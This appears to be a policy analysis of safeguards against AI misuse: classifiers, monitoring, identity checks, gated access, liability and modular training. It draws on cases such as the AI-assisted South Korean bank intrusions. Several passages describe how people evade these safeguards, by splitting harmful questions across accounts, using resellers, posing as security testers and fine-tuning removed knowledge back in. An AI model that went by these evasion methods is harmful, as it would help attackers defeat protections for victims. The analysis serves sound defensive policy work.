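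Child-safety rules are another possible influence, because Claude is for adults only. OpenAI faced the same problem and limited friction even though lawmakers were paying attention. In January 2026 it began using software to estimate ChatGPT users' ages from how they used the service. Users judged to be under 18 got a more restricted version, and adults could correct a mistake with a selfie or an ID, so most adults never had to prove their age. The checks were meant to protect young users from harm, including harm from the chatbot itself, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat adults who might harm others.

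### Restricted access to Mythos

Anthropic gave up more when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026. The company warned that the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws made it too dangerous to release widely. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's plan, announced the same month, to open its security models to thousands of verified people. Anthropic's customers could not get Mythos Preview by verifying their identity, so almost all of them had to do without it.

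A shortage of computing power could make such a restriction much cheaper than it looks. Axios noted that models with these abilities take a lot of computing power to run. If Anthropic could not have served more customers, it lost no sales by turning them away, and the lost margin in the cost model would be close to zero. Warning that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for its capabilities.

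The shortage explanation was plausible in April but became much weaker in June, when Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and limited Mythos 5, the same underlying model, to approved defenders. Answering a question with Mythos 5 should take about as much computing power as with Fable 5, so a shortage cannot explain why Anthropic restricted only Mythos 5. The simplest explanation is that the company was worried about misuse.

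The June arrangement also cost Anthropic less than the April one, because the company could now sell most of the model's abilities to everyone and lose revenue mainly where its classifiers intervened. Anthropic accepted a broad restriction while it had no public version with safeguards it trusted, then replaced that restriction with classifiers for the public and gated access for a few. The order of events counts against the claim that developers try low-friction safeguards first, but the outcome fits the claim much better.

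### Pressure from the American government

Anthropic did not choose all of the restrictions on its models. On 12 June 2026, days after it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Because the withdrawal was forced, it is not evidence of how much revenue the company would have given up voluntarily.

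The episode may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to add a stricter cybersecurity classifier before it brought Fable 5 back. Anthropic had just lost its best products for almost three weeks, which gave it a strong commercial reason to avoid another withdrawal. Export controls give developers a separate reason to find out who their customers are, because the rules depend on where customers are and sometimes on their nationality.

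OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare argued that the United States now had a licensing system for AI models in practice, even though the relevant executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Under these conditions, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer restricted a model on its own judgement or because the government asked it to.

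The June controls cannot have caused these measures, because Trusted Access for Cyber began in February, and both the restriction on Mythos Preview and the identity checks on Claude were in place by April. Developers may have come under private pressure earlier, and they may also have hoped that acting early would persuade the government to leave them alone.

### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a more direct sacrifice, having delayed some launches to improve its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in an essay that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The pause would last until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, which did not meet the standard it thought more capable models required.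 In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate decision to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Customers kept the models they already had, so the pause did not add a step for anyone to complete. But they went without better models, and some may have turned to competitors. The pause suggests that a developer does not always put growth ahead of preventing misuse. By contrast, the company launched Fable 5 without waiting for more precise classifiers.

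The company may have lost less than this suggests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the pause, because the essay they were reacting to contained several decisions, and rumours had circulated over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But investors didn't obviously punish the company for the pause either.

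In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also says that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which he says then tend to take more interest in the same practices. A safeguard that attracts skilled staff has a private benefit that the cost model leaves out. This makes Anthropic's sacrifices less surprising, though they may still have outweighed any benefit it expected.

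Anthropic chose to wait for better classifiers, though it could have tried to release the new models to anyone who passed an identity check. Perhaps it thought such a check would stop too few attackers, which is a reasonable worry when criminals can buy verified accounts. But the choice also means that the company preferred to sell nothing new until it had a safeguard most customers would hardly notice.

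### Which way the cases point

OpenAI's handling of computer security is the best support for the claim. The company trained its models to refuse before it offered identity checks, and it released even Astra to the public without requiring Daybreak approval. Daybreak adds little support, because the desire to keep professional customers would have been reason enough to create something like it. That motive is a weaker explanation for the limits on the Blue tier, which frustrate those customers.

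The restriction on Mythos Preview and the release pause are evidence against the claim. Both times, Anthropic held back a product that many people would have paid for, citing misuse. This shows that a developer can accept a large commercial cost, at least for a few months and when it considers its other safeguards inadequate, but not that it will ask millions of existing customers to identify themselves, which neither company has done.

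The identity checks on Claude are too narrow and serve too many purposes to settle the matter. OpenAI's organisation checks are broader, and they count against the idea that developers avoid friction for its own sake. But if their main purpose was to stop copying, they support the view that developers accept friction when they would bear the loss themselves. OpenAI stood to bear most of the loss from copying, and its checks caused the most widespread friction of any of these cases.

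## What remains uncovered

The table below rates four kinds of safeguard against eight kinds of misuse. "Covered" means that the safeguard would probably stop most attempts or, in the last row, identify most culprits. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. They assume that the developer hosts the model, except in the row on open-weight copies.

| Type of misuse | Data filtering | Refusals and classifiers | Background monitoring | Identity checks and gated access |
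|---|---|---|---|---|
| An openly harmful request | Partly: removes rare knowledge, not common skills | Covered: the wording gives the purpose away | Partly: may notice only after the model has answered | Partly: deters people who fear being identified |
| An ambiguous request | Partly: removes the answer for everyone | Partly: must treat the engineer and the thief alike | Partly: later requests may reveal the purpose | Covered: few thieves can prove they have a suitable job |
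| Harm assembled from harmless-looking requests | Partly: missing facts stay missing however someone asks | Uncovered: each request passes on its own | Partly: can connect requests within one account | Partly: works only if the check applies to the whole subject |
| A banned user who returns | Uncovered: cannot tell users apart | Uncovered: treats the new account like any other | Partly: may recognise a device or payment card | Partly: the user needs another identity |
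| Many coordinated accounts | Uncovered: cannot tell accounts apart | Uncovered: each account's requests look normal | Partly: accounts may share habits or payment details | Partly: each account needs an identity |
| A modified open-weight copy | Partly: fine-tuning has to put the knowledge back | Uncovered: users can remove both | Uncovered: the developer sees nothing | Uncovered: there is no account to check |
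| A verified insider | Uncovered: may already have the missing knowledge | Partly: approval relaxes some refusals, not all | Partly: unusual use may stand out | Uncovered: the insider passes every check |
| An incident that needs a culprit traced | Uncovered: leaves no record of users | Uncovered: judges text, not people | Partly: leads to an account, not a person | Partly: the name may be stolen or borrowed |

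Only two of the 32 cells are rated "covered", and neither rating indicates complete protection. Attackers can sometimes disguise an openly harmful request well enough to get an answer, and criminals can buy identities. However, several safeguards with partial ratings in the same row may together provide reasonable protection. Rate limits would improve few of these ratings, because they slow down only people who need many answers from one account.

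Most gaps left by low-friction safeguards arise because the developer does not know who is using the model. The developer cannot tell when several accounts belong to one person, stop a banned user from returning or give investigators a reliable name.

### Harm spread over requests and accounts

To catch someone who splits a dangerous project into ordinary questions, a developer can add up the evidence across each account's questions. Suppose that one user in a million wants to alter a virus to cause harm, and that this user is twice as likely as anyone else to ask each of 20 particular questions. After one such question, the odds that the user is an attacker are about two in a million. The odds double with every question, so after all 20 they have grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and are roughly even. The developer could then reasonably have someone review the account.

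If the attacker spreads the questions over four accounts, the odds for each account reach only 32 in a million, or about one in 31,000. The developer can combine the evidence only by working out that one person controls all four. Even within a single account, the evidence would build up more slowly than in this example, because a student who asks one question about viral proteins is likely to ask several more.

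A developer that does not know its users' names can look for accounts that share a payment card, device or internet address. This works best against careless people. Okta found more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video service from just 251 internet addresses, an average of over 400 per address, which is easy to notice. But people who run such bots can also send their traffic through ordinary household connections, and a company that blocks those connections risks blocking real customers.

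Coordinated accounts can do a lot before a developer stops them, even when the developer is the main victim. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak. That averages about 860 a day per account, which a programmer running AI agents might also reach. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to prevent the copying, so weak incentives cannot explain its scale.

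Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Even if Anthropic had identified the holders of the accounts used for this, it would not have learned who wrote the requests.

### Bans that do not last

Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. This count does not show how many people used the accounts or how many of them returned with a new email address.

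A ban may have little effect on someone who buys access from a reseller, because it falls on the reseller's account. Okta describes resellers that offer customer support when a developer closes an account. Some also connect to several developers' models, which keeps interruptions short. The resellers accept cryptocurrency, and many ask for no personal information, so they may not know who caused the ban either.

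### Accounts that Anthropic closed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic banned the accounts in each case, according to *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026). Several cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The suspects took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. After breaking into a software company, one of them extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

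These bans came after serious harm, so monitoring was only a partial success. Identity checks might have deterred some of the criminals, but they would not have been enough. The group stole several API keys, the long passwords that a company's software uses to connect to a model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a genuine customer, who would have passed any identity check. To catch the thieves, Anthropic had to notice a change in how someone was using the account.

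A record of honest work does not prove good intent either. One attacker claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 rewards for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. If so, the attacker could have shown a developer real evidence of defensive work when applying for gated access.

Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these operations. That is encouraging, because those models had the strictest classifiers or the tightest access. But Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, Fable was publicly available for only about two months of the period, and the criminals were succeeding with older models.

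Closing an account is much easier than finding out who used it. Anthropic says in *Threat Intelligence* that it identifies the people behind an operation "where the evidence allows". An attacker's skill used to help investigators work out who was responsible, since only well-resourced groups could run the most complex operations. Anthropic now considers skill an unreliable clue, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that would recently have needed a team of specialists. One of the ShinyHunters suspects carelessly exposed a server address and several passwords, which helped investigators.

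### What access controls would also miss

Insiders are a problem for almost every safeguard. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. A virologist who decides to cause harm can give a real name and employer, and has a good reason to ask about viruses. Developers can keep records of approved users' requests and look for work that doesn't match the stated project, but a dangerous experiment may closely resemble the approved one.

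Access controls don't stop people who run a model on their own computers, because they don't need an account. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had done this.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, a hacker used AI to break into several South Korean financial companies. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that Shinhan Bank alone lost data on about 25,000 customers, including their incomes and loan limits. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed break-ins at 16 companies, affecting roughly 100,000 people, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). The same person may not have carried out all the break-ins.

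The security company CrowdStrike published its findings on the attack on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker mainly used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that directs an AI model to search for weaknesses in a network. The model was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, whose weights are public.

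The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and asked Claude for help finding places to sell the stolen data. But Claude Code can run on other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that at least some sessions used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, or Grok 4.6, so it is uncertain how much Anthropic's models contributed.

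An identity check by Anthropic would probably not have prevented the break-ins, since the main tool relied on a different company's model. A check by DeepSeek might not have worked either. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached the model through a reseller, in which case DeepSeek would have checked only the reseller. If DeepSeek had made resellers verify their own customers, the attacker could have switched to another company hosting the same weights. Switching might still have delayed someone with little experience.

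Filtering the model's training data looks even less promising, because the attacker exploited website weaknesses that programmers also need to know about. Stricter refusals might have helped more, but the attacker described the work as a security test, as a genuine tester would.

Monitoring probably had the best chance of working of any safeguard on the AI side. An agent that probes one bank after another produces a more suspicious pattern than any single request, and whoever was running the model could have looked for that pattern. The reseller would have mixed the agent's requests with those of other customers, but the banks' names would still have appeared in them. But neither the reseller nor DeepSeek would have borne much of the banks' losses, so neither had a strong commercial reason to look.

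The banks could have done more to prevent the attacks than any AI company. Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attacks, told Moon that AI had supplied the attacker's skills but that poor security had let the attacks succeed. Several companies lost data through supporting systems, such as those for employees or loan brokers, rather than their core banking systems. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the way the attacker got in supports it.

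ARTEX's developer stopped publishing its source code after the attacks (The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, 2026), but this was too late to stop the tool from spreading. Within two weeks, at least 50 copies and variants were in circulation (최 (2026), in *[단독] 원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산…中 AI 해킹도구 '아르텍스' 한국어판까지 등장*).

### How investigators found a suspect

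CrowdStrike's lead came from files the attacker had left publicly accessible online. They included records of Claude Code sessions. In one, the user asked for help writing a CV as a security researcher. The CV gave a location in southern China and an age of 26.

A verified name on one of the AI accounts could have helped police confirm or rule out the person in the CV. Lee reported that the user had first entered a birth date that would make them 19, and that nobody had confirmed the details. Police had linked 28 internet addresses to the attacks, but most of them concealed the attacker's real location. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better, because the attacker "was hiding behind nothing at all". This is right about the files but goes too far given the unconfirmed account details and concealed locations.

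Avis is more convincing on whether the case justifies checking everyone. The attacker could choose between several models and a reseller, so a register would have helped only if it covered whichever service the attacker used. But the case doesn't show that investigators can manage without names, because a more careful attacker would not have left the files open.

### How much harm lies in the gap

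Nobody has measured how much misuse gets past low-friction safeguards, or how much of it access controls would stop. Suppose, in the worked example, that $20 million of harm remains each year after the developer adopts its cheaper safeguards. If half of this comes from people who would switch to an open-weight model, and an identity check would stop 60 per cent of the rest, the check would prevent $6 million of harm a year. The other $14 million would remain even if the developer did not care about losing customers. As open-weight models improve, more of the harm comes from people who would switch to them, which a developer's identity checks cannot prevent.

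These proportions probably vary widely between subjects. In biology, the worst outcome could be far more serious than a stolen database, but the best evidence on how much AI helps beginners is fairly reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the process of producing a virus. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, although it led to modest gains in intermediate progress.

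The trial is good evidence that practical skill was still a barrier for most beginners in mid-2025, but it does not show that the models gave no help. If five of about 76 people had finished without AI and ten of 77 had finished with it, the success rate would have roughly doubled, but a difference of five people could easily arise by chance. The result also applies to novices, and Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

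The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. According to a later analysis described by Chan and colleagues, trials like this understate the risk, and current models can accurately guide someone through recreating a known virus. Accurate instructions don't guarantee a successful experiment, so the analysis doesn't overturn the trial's result, but it is a reason to repeat the trial with newer models. In another 2026 study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on biological tasks they could do on a computer. This result is compatible with the trial's if AI helps much more with analysis than with laboratory work.

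That difference makes the trial a poor guide to cyber misuse. A novice in a laboratory still has to handle the materials, whereas a hacker can let the model carry out most of the attack. When Moon asked what AI had enabled the relatively unskilled attacker in South Korea to do, Meyers answered, "All of it." This is one investigator's view of one case, and nobody knows how far the same person would have got with older hacking tools against such weak defences. Researchers could measure this with a randomised trial in which novices try to break into a simulated bank and only half of them can use AI.

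## What could change the incentive

The developer in the worked example rejects an identity check on all 10 million users because it would cost $50 million and save the developer only $10 million. Laws, industry agreements and better technology could each change those numbers. The table shows invented cases.

| Change | Benefit to the developer | Cost of checking everyone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
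| None | $10 million | $50 million | Reject |
| The developer bears 30 per cent of the harm | $30 million | $50 million | Reject |
| Every competitor adds the same check, so only 1 per cent of users leave | $10 million | $26 million | Reject |
| Both of these changes | $30 million | $26 million | Adopt |
| Each check costs 10 cents and only 1 per cent of users leave | $10 million | $7 million | Adopt |

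Two moderate changes can succeed together when either would fail alone. Even then, the check would be wasteful if a data filter had already prevented most of the harm.

### Liability

Liability raises s, the share of the harm that the developer bears, but the size of the increase depends on how often victims can prove their case. If the law required full compensation but victims could trace only one attack in ten to a model, the developer would expect to pay for only 10 per cent of the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which found that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, and suggest that better detection may achieve more than higher penalties.

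Who is liable also affects who checks customers. Suppose a small company builds a coding assistant on a developer's model, and a thief uses it to write an exploit. If victims can sue only the thief, neither company gains much by checking him. If they can sue the small company, it has a reason to check its customers, but it may go bankrupt before it has fully compensated the victims of a large theft. If they can sue the developer, it will want to vet every business that buys access and make those businesses verify their users. It may also turn away small or unusual businesses whose fees do not justify the risk.

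Curl and Rozenshtein describe a legal principle that places liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. They suggest that for deliberate misuse this may be the user, who decides whether to cause harm. That seems fair, but it will not deter a thief who expects not to be caught. To prevent such thefts, a legislature has to place the duty on someone who can be found and held liable.

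Whether the developer or the small company is liable may matter less than it seems. Tsoy also analyses the supply-chain model with the provider liable for accidents, and finds results much like those when its customers bear the cost. Companies that bargain over a price can pass expected costs to each other, although this works badly if one of them could not pay a large claim.

Current American law offers little to victims of misuse. The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI that Curl and Rozenshtein describe concern users who died by suicide, not strangers whom a user attacked. California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but victims still have to prove the rest of their case. American courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for someone else's deliberate crime unless the company should have foreseen it. A developer that had predicted the misuse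 in its own tests would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable, which could discourage developers from testing.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not by itself reduce what the manufacturer owes. But courts have yet to decide whether helping a criminal makes a model defective. The directive also covers injuries and damage to individuals' property, not a company's financial losses, so it would do little to compensate a bank robbed by hackers.

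### Insurance

No developer can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so even strict liability gives it too little reason to prevent one. Curl and Rozenshtein mention compulsory insurance and an industry-wide fund as possible remedies, citing the American system for nuclear power. Each reactor operator buys insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than the policy covers, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety, but someone else must bear any loss above the limit.

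An insurer could charge less to developers that verify customers who ask for exploits. Cyber insurers did something similar after heavy ransomware losses around 2020, when many began requiring customers to use a second proof of identity when logging in. Those insurers had years of claims to learn from, whereas data on AI misuse is scarce.

Some insurers would prefer to exclude AI risks altogether. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions, and to require leading developers that win public contracts to carry explicit cover for AI risks. However, liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes, so it adds little pressure where victims cannot sue.

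### What the new rules require

If a rule required every developer to add a check, each would lose fewer customers by adding it. The main rules on advanced AI do not require such a check.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can comply by following a code of practice or by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's section on severe risks, lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples. They include filtering training data, training a model to refuse, and releasing it in stages, for instance to vetted users first. A developer can therefore comply without ever checking anyone's identity.

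The code could push developers towards access controls indirectly. Developers' safeguards have to withstand attempts to evade them or remove them by fine-tuning, and developers must not release a model until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. A developer whose classifiers could not withstand such attempts might have to restrict access. But each developer proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and must justify it to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strict it will be.

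California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers still choose their own safeguards. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the state's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A single maximum penalty equals 1 per cent of the harm in the worked example. Penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little, and many existing frameworks are already vague.

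New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which was due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not require identity checks either.

The American government's voluntary framework applies before a model's release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the June 2026 order behind it. Officials would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models to cover. Developers would give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a covered model to "trusted partners", whom the two sides would choose together. This form of gated access determines who gets a model first but does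 not restrict who may use it later.

An official told reporters that the administration had completed the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government had still not published it by mid-October. It was also unclear which models the framework covered, so customers and competitors could not tell whether developers were expected to check users. A secret rule also does little to reassure a developer that its competitors face the same burden.

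### Agreements between competitors

Companies that make synthetic DNA have shown that competitors can agree to check their customers without a law requiring it. In 2009 several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen both orders and buyers. A customer cannot avoid the screening by switching from one member to another.

The agreement has not made screening reliable, however. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, some of them members of the consortium, and 36 sent them. The researchers had split and altered their orders to avoid detection, much as someone might divide a dangerous question among several AI accounts.

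AI developers would also have to consider competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals about the terms they offer customers. They could reduce the risk of breaking it by asking a government to approve a common standard, which might also make the standard easier to enforce. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that relying indefinitely on voluntary commitments could mean a decade without enforceable accountability.

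### Users and developers outside the rules

A common rule removes the penalty for moving first only among the companies it covers. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, including Chinese ones, but a thief can download a model or use a reseller elsewhere. Even the code allows for such alternatives, since developers that follow it do not have to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already free to download.

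A check on hosted models could still give defenders time to find and repair flaws. If open models are four to seven months behind, as the UK institute estimated, restricting a new hacking ability might keep it from many criminals for about half a year.

Rules can also favour large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 5 cents per user for a developer with 100 million users, but $50 per user for one with 100,000, which would take most of the $60 margin in the worked example. Tsoy found that minimum safety standards raise investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits and may drive a provider out of the market. That model does not include catastrophic harm, and preventing such harm is the main argument for strict standards.

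Lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the European code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's threshold for computing power could cover hundreds of models within a few years. But a small company can also publish a dangerous model. Curl and Rozenshtein note that rules that bind only established companies may shift activity to less scrupulous providers where new companies can enter the market easily.

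### Checks that ask for less

Developers can reduce friction by checking identity only for risky capabilities, but the result depends on how they define those capabilities. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of AI systems. Anyone could use the least capable systems anonymously. Identity checks in the middle tier would become stricter as capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and only for vetted purposes.

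This proposal would require a check before anyone could use the system at all, so even someone who wanted a recipe from the best chatbot would need approval. Developers sell their best models to millions of people and would lose far more customers this way than by checking only those who ask for exploits. Toh and Jain do not estimate how much misuse their tiers would prevent.

A reusable credential would let people pass a check once and use the result with many developers. Suppose a bank that has verified the engineer's passport gives her a digital token to show to AI developers. If the bank recorded which token it gave her, it could help a developer link her name to everything she asked. In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum devised the blind signature, which can prevent this.

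A toy version uses only the numbers from 0 to 54, replacing any larger result with its remainder after division by 55. The bank publishes the power 3 and keeps the power 27 secret. Raising a number to both powers in turn, in either order, gives back the original number.

1. The engineer's phone picks a random token, 8, and a random disguise, 2. It multiplies 8 by 2³ to get 64, which becomes 9, and sends 9 to the bank.
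2. The bank confirms who she is and signs the 9 by raising it to the power 27. The result is 4.
3. Her phone removes the disguise by dividing 4 by 2. This leaves 2, which is the bank's signature on her original token.
4. She shows the developer the token 8 and the signature 2. The developer calculates 2³ = 8, which confirms that the bank signed the token.

The bank saw only the 9, so it cannot recognise the token later. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes the secret power practically impossible to work out. Newer anonymous credentials extend the idea to facts about a person. The engineer could prove that she works for a security company without revealing her name or which company.

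Developers can still use such a credential to enforce bans and rate limits. Her phone could give each developer a different pseudonym, and use the same one each time she contacted that developer. A banned user could not return with the same credential, and someone who wanted 1,000 accounts would need 1,000 credentials. But after an attack, investigators would have a pseudonym instead of a name, and two developers could not tell that they had banned the same person. A trusted organisation could hold the names and reveal them under a court order, but this would bring back the danger to dissidents and journalists.

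Louisiana's age check and the AgeGuardian experiment suggest that greater privacy may keep few extra customers. However, neither shows how people would respond to a credential they already had on their phones and used for other purposes. Many Europeans may soon have one, because EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026.

Universities and employers could also confirm facts about users. Many academic publishers already let readers log in through their university, which can confirm that someone is a member without giving a name. An AI developer could use the same method to recognise virologists. However, the pirate library Sci-Hub obtained millions of papers partly by using other people's university logins, so a developer would need stronger protection for dangerous capabilities. Independent researchers would need another way to verify their expertise,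 because they have no institution to confirm it.

### One model with removable knowledge

A developer could give approved users a model that knows about viruses and everyone else one that does not. Training a separate model for each group is expensive, so Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a way to get a similar result from one training run. Their method, called GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment it worked as follows:

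1. The developer sorts the training data into general text and sensitive subjects.
2. When the model trains on general text, the main part of the model learns from it. A randomly chosen module is switched on a fifth of the time, so that the main part learns to work with or without the modules.
3. When the model trains on a sensitive subject, the module for that subject always learns, but the main part learns only half the time. Much of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module.
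4. After training, the developer switches a module on for approved users and off for everyone else.

The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language. They compared it with five models trained on filtered data, one with none of the special subjects and four with one each. GRAM kept and removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, using a fifth of the training computation. The modules also worked in combination, so four of them could provide 16 versions of the model.

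GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. On the removed subject, the filtered models performed as if they had received 85 per cent of the normal training, compared with 60 per cent for GRAM. This advantage is useful because any real filter will miss some documents. But 60 per cent is still far from complete removal, partly because general text teaches a model a lot about the language of any subject.

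The team also compared GRAM with filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and both methods removed knowledge more effectively in larger models. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because the researchers trained each of the two largest sizes only once, and GRAM's score for retained virology knowledge at 5 billion weights did not fit the trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 500 times as many weights as the largest model they tested.

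GRAM's resistance to fine-tuning is also uncertain. It held up much better than a method that tries to erase knowledge after training, but the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with only about half a million tokens. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many. This uncertainty matters more for a model published with its sensitive modules removed than for a hosted model, where the developer controls fine-tuning.

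The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with an attack. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, so the result does not show that GRAM can separate writing exploits from ordinary programming. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate overlapping abilities cleanly, and that they do not know how the modules would be affected by later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions.

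If the method works at full scale, it will make access tiers cheaper to offer, but the developer will still have to decide who gets each module. The vaccine scientist could get the virology module once someone confirmed her job. The developer would still be unable to tell the engineer from the thief until one of them proved who she was.

### Checking safeguards that nobody sees

Customers cannot see what a developer removed from its training data. A developer that spends $5 million on a thorough filter may therefore get no more credit than one that spends $50,000 on a poor filter and describes it in the same words. If independent audits showed customers, insurers and regulators the difference, the developer with the better filter could get more credit.

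Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine confidential information about a company's models, security and decisions, and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. They define four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company told them. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet, and only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company.

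An auditor could test a data filter with the methods used in *Deep Ignorance*. To test monitoring, the auditor could open accounts that imitate an attack and record how long the developer takes to notice. Identity checks need testing too, because a visible check may still be careless. The auditor could pose as a customer and record what proof of identity the developer asks for, much as *Global Shell Games* did with firms that set up companies.

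Audits can quickly go out of date, as the changes between the two rounds of *BioTIER* tests suggest. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, with automated monitoring between full audits.

An auditor also has a reason to please the company that pays it. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, one of its largest clients, before Enron collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues recommend finding other ways to pay auditors and creating a body to supervise them. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, but their concern about companies checking themselves is reasonable.

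California considered compulsory audits but left them out of SB 53, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The European code goes further by requiring developers that follow it to test how well their safeguards survive evasion and fine-tuning. These developers must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

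The developer sends the results to the AI Office, so the regulator may learn how well a filter works while customers do not. A published summary would let customers compare developers without giving attackers a list of the deleted documents. For a filter, it could include how much dangerous knowledge the model retained and how much fine-tuning it took to restore the rest.
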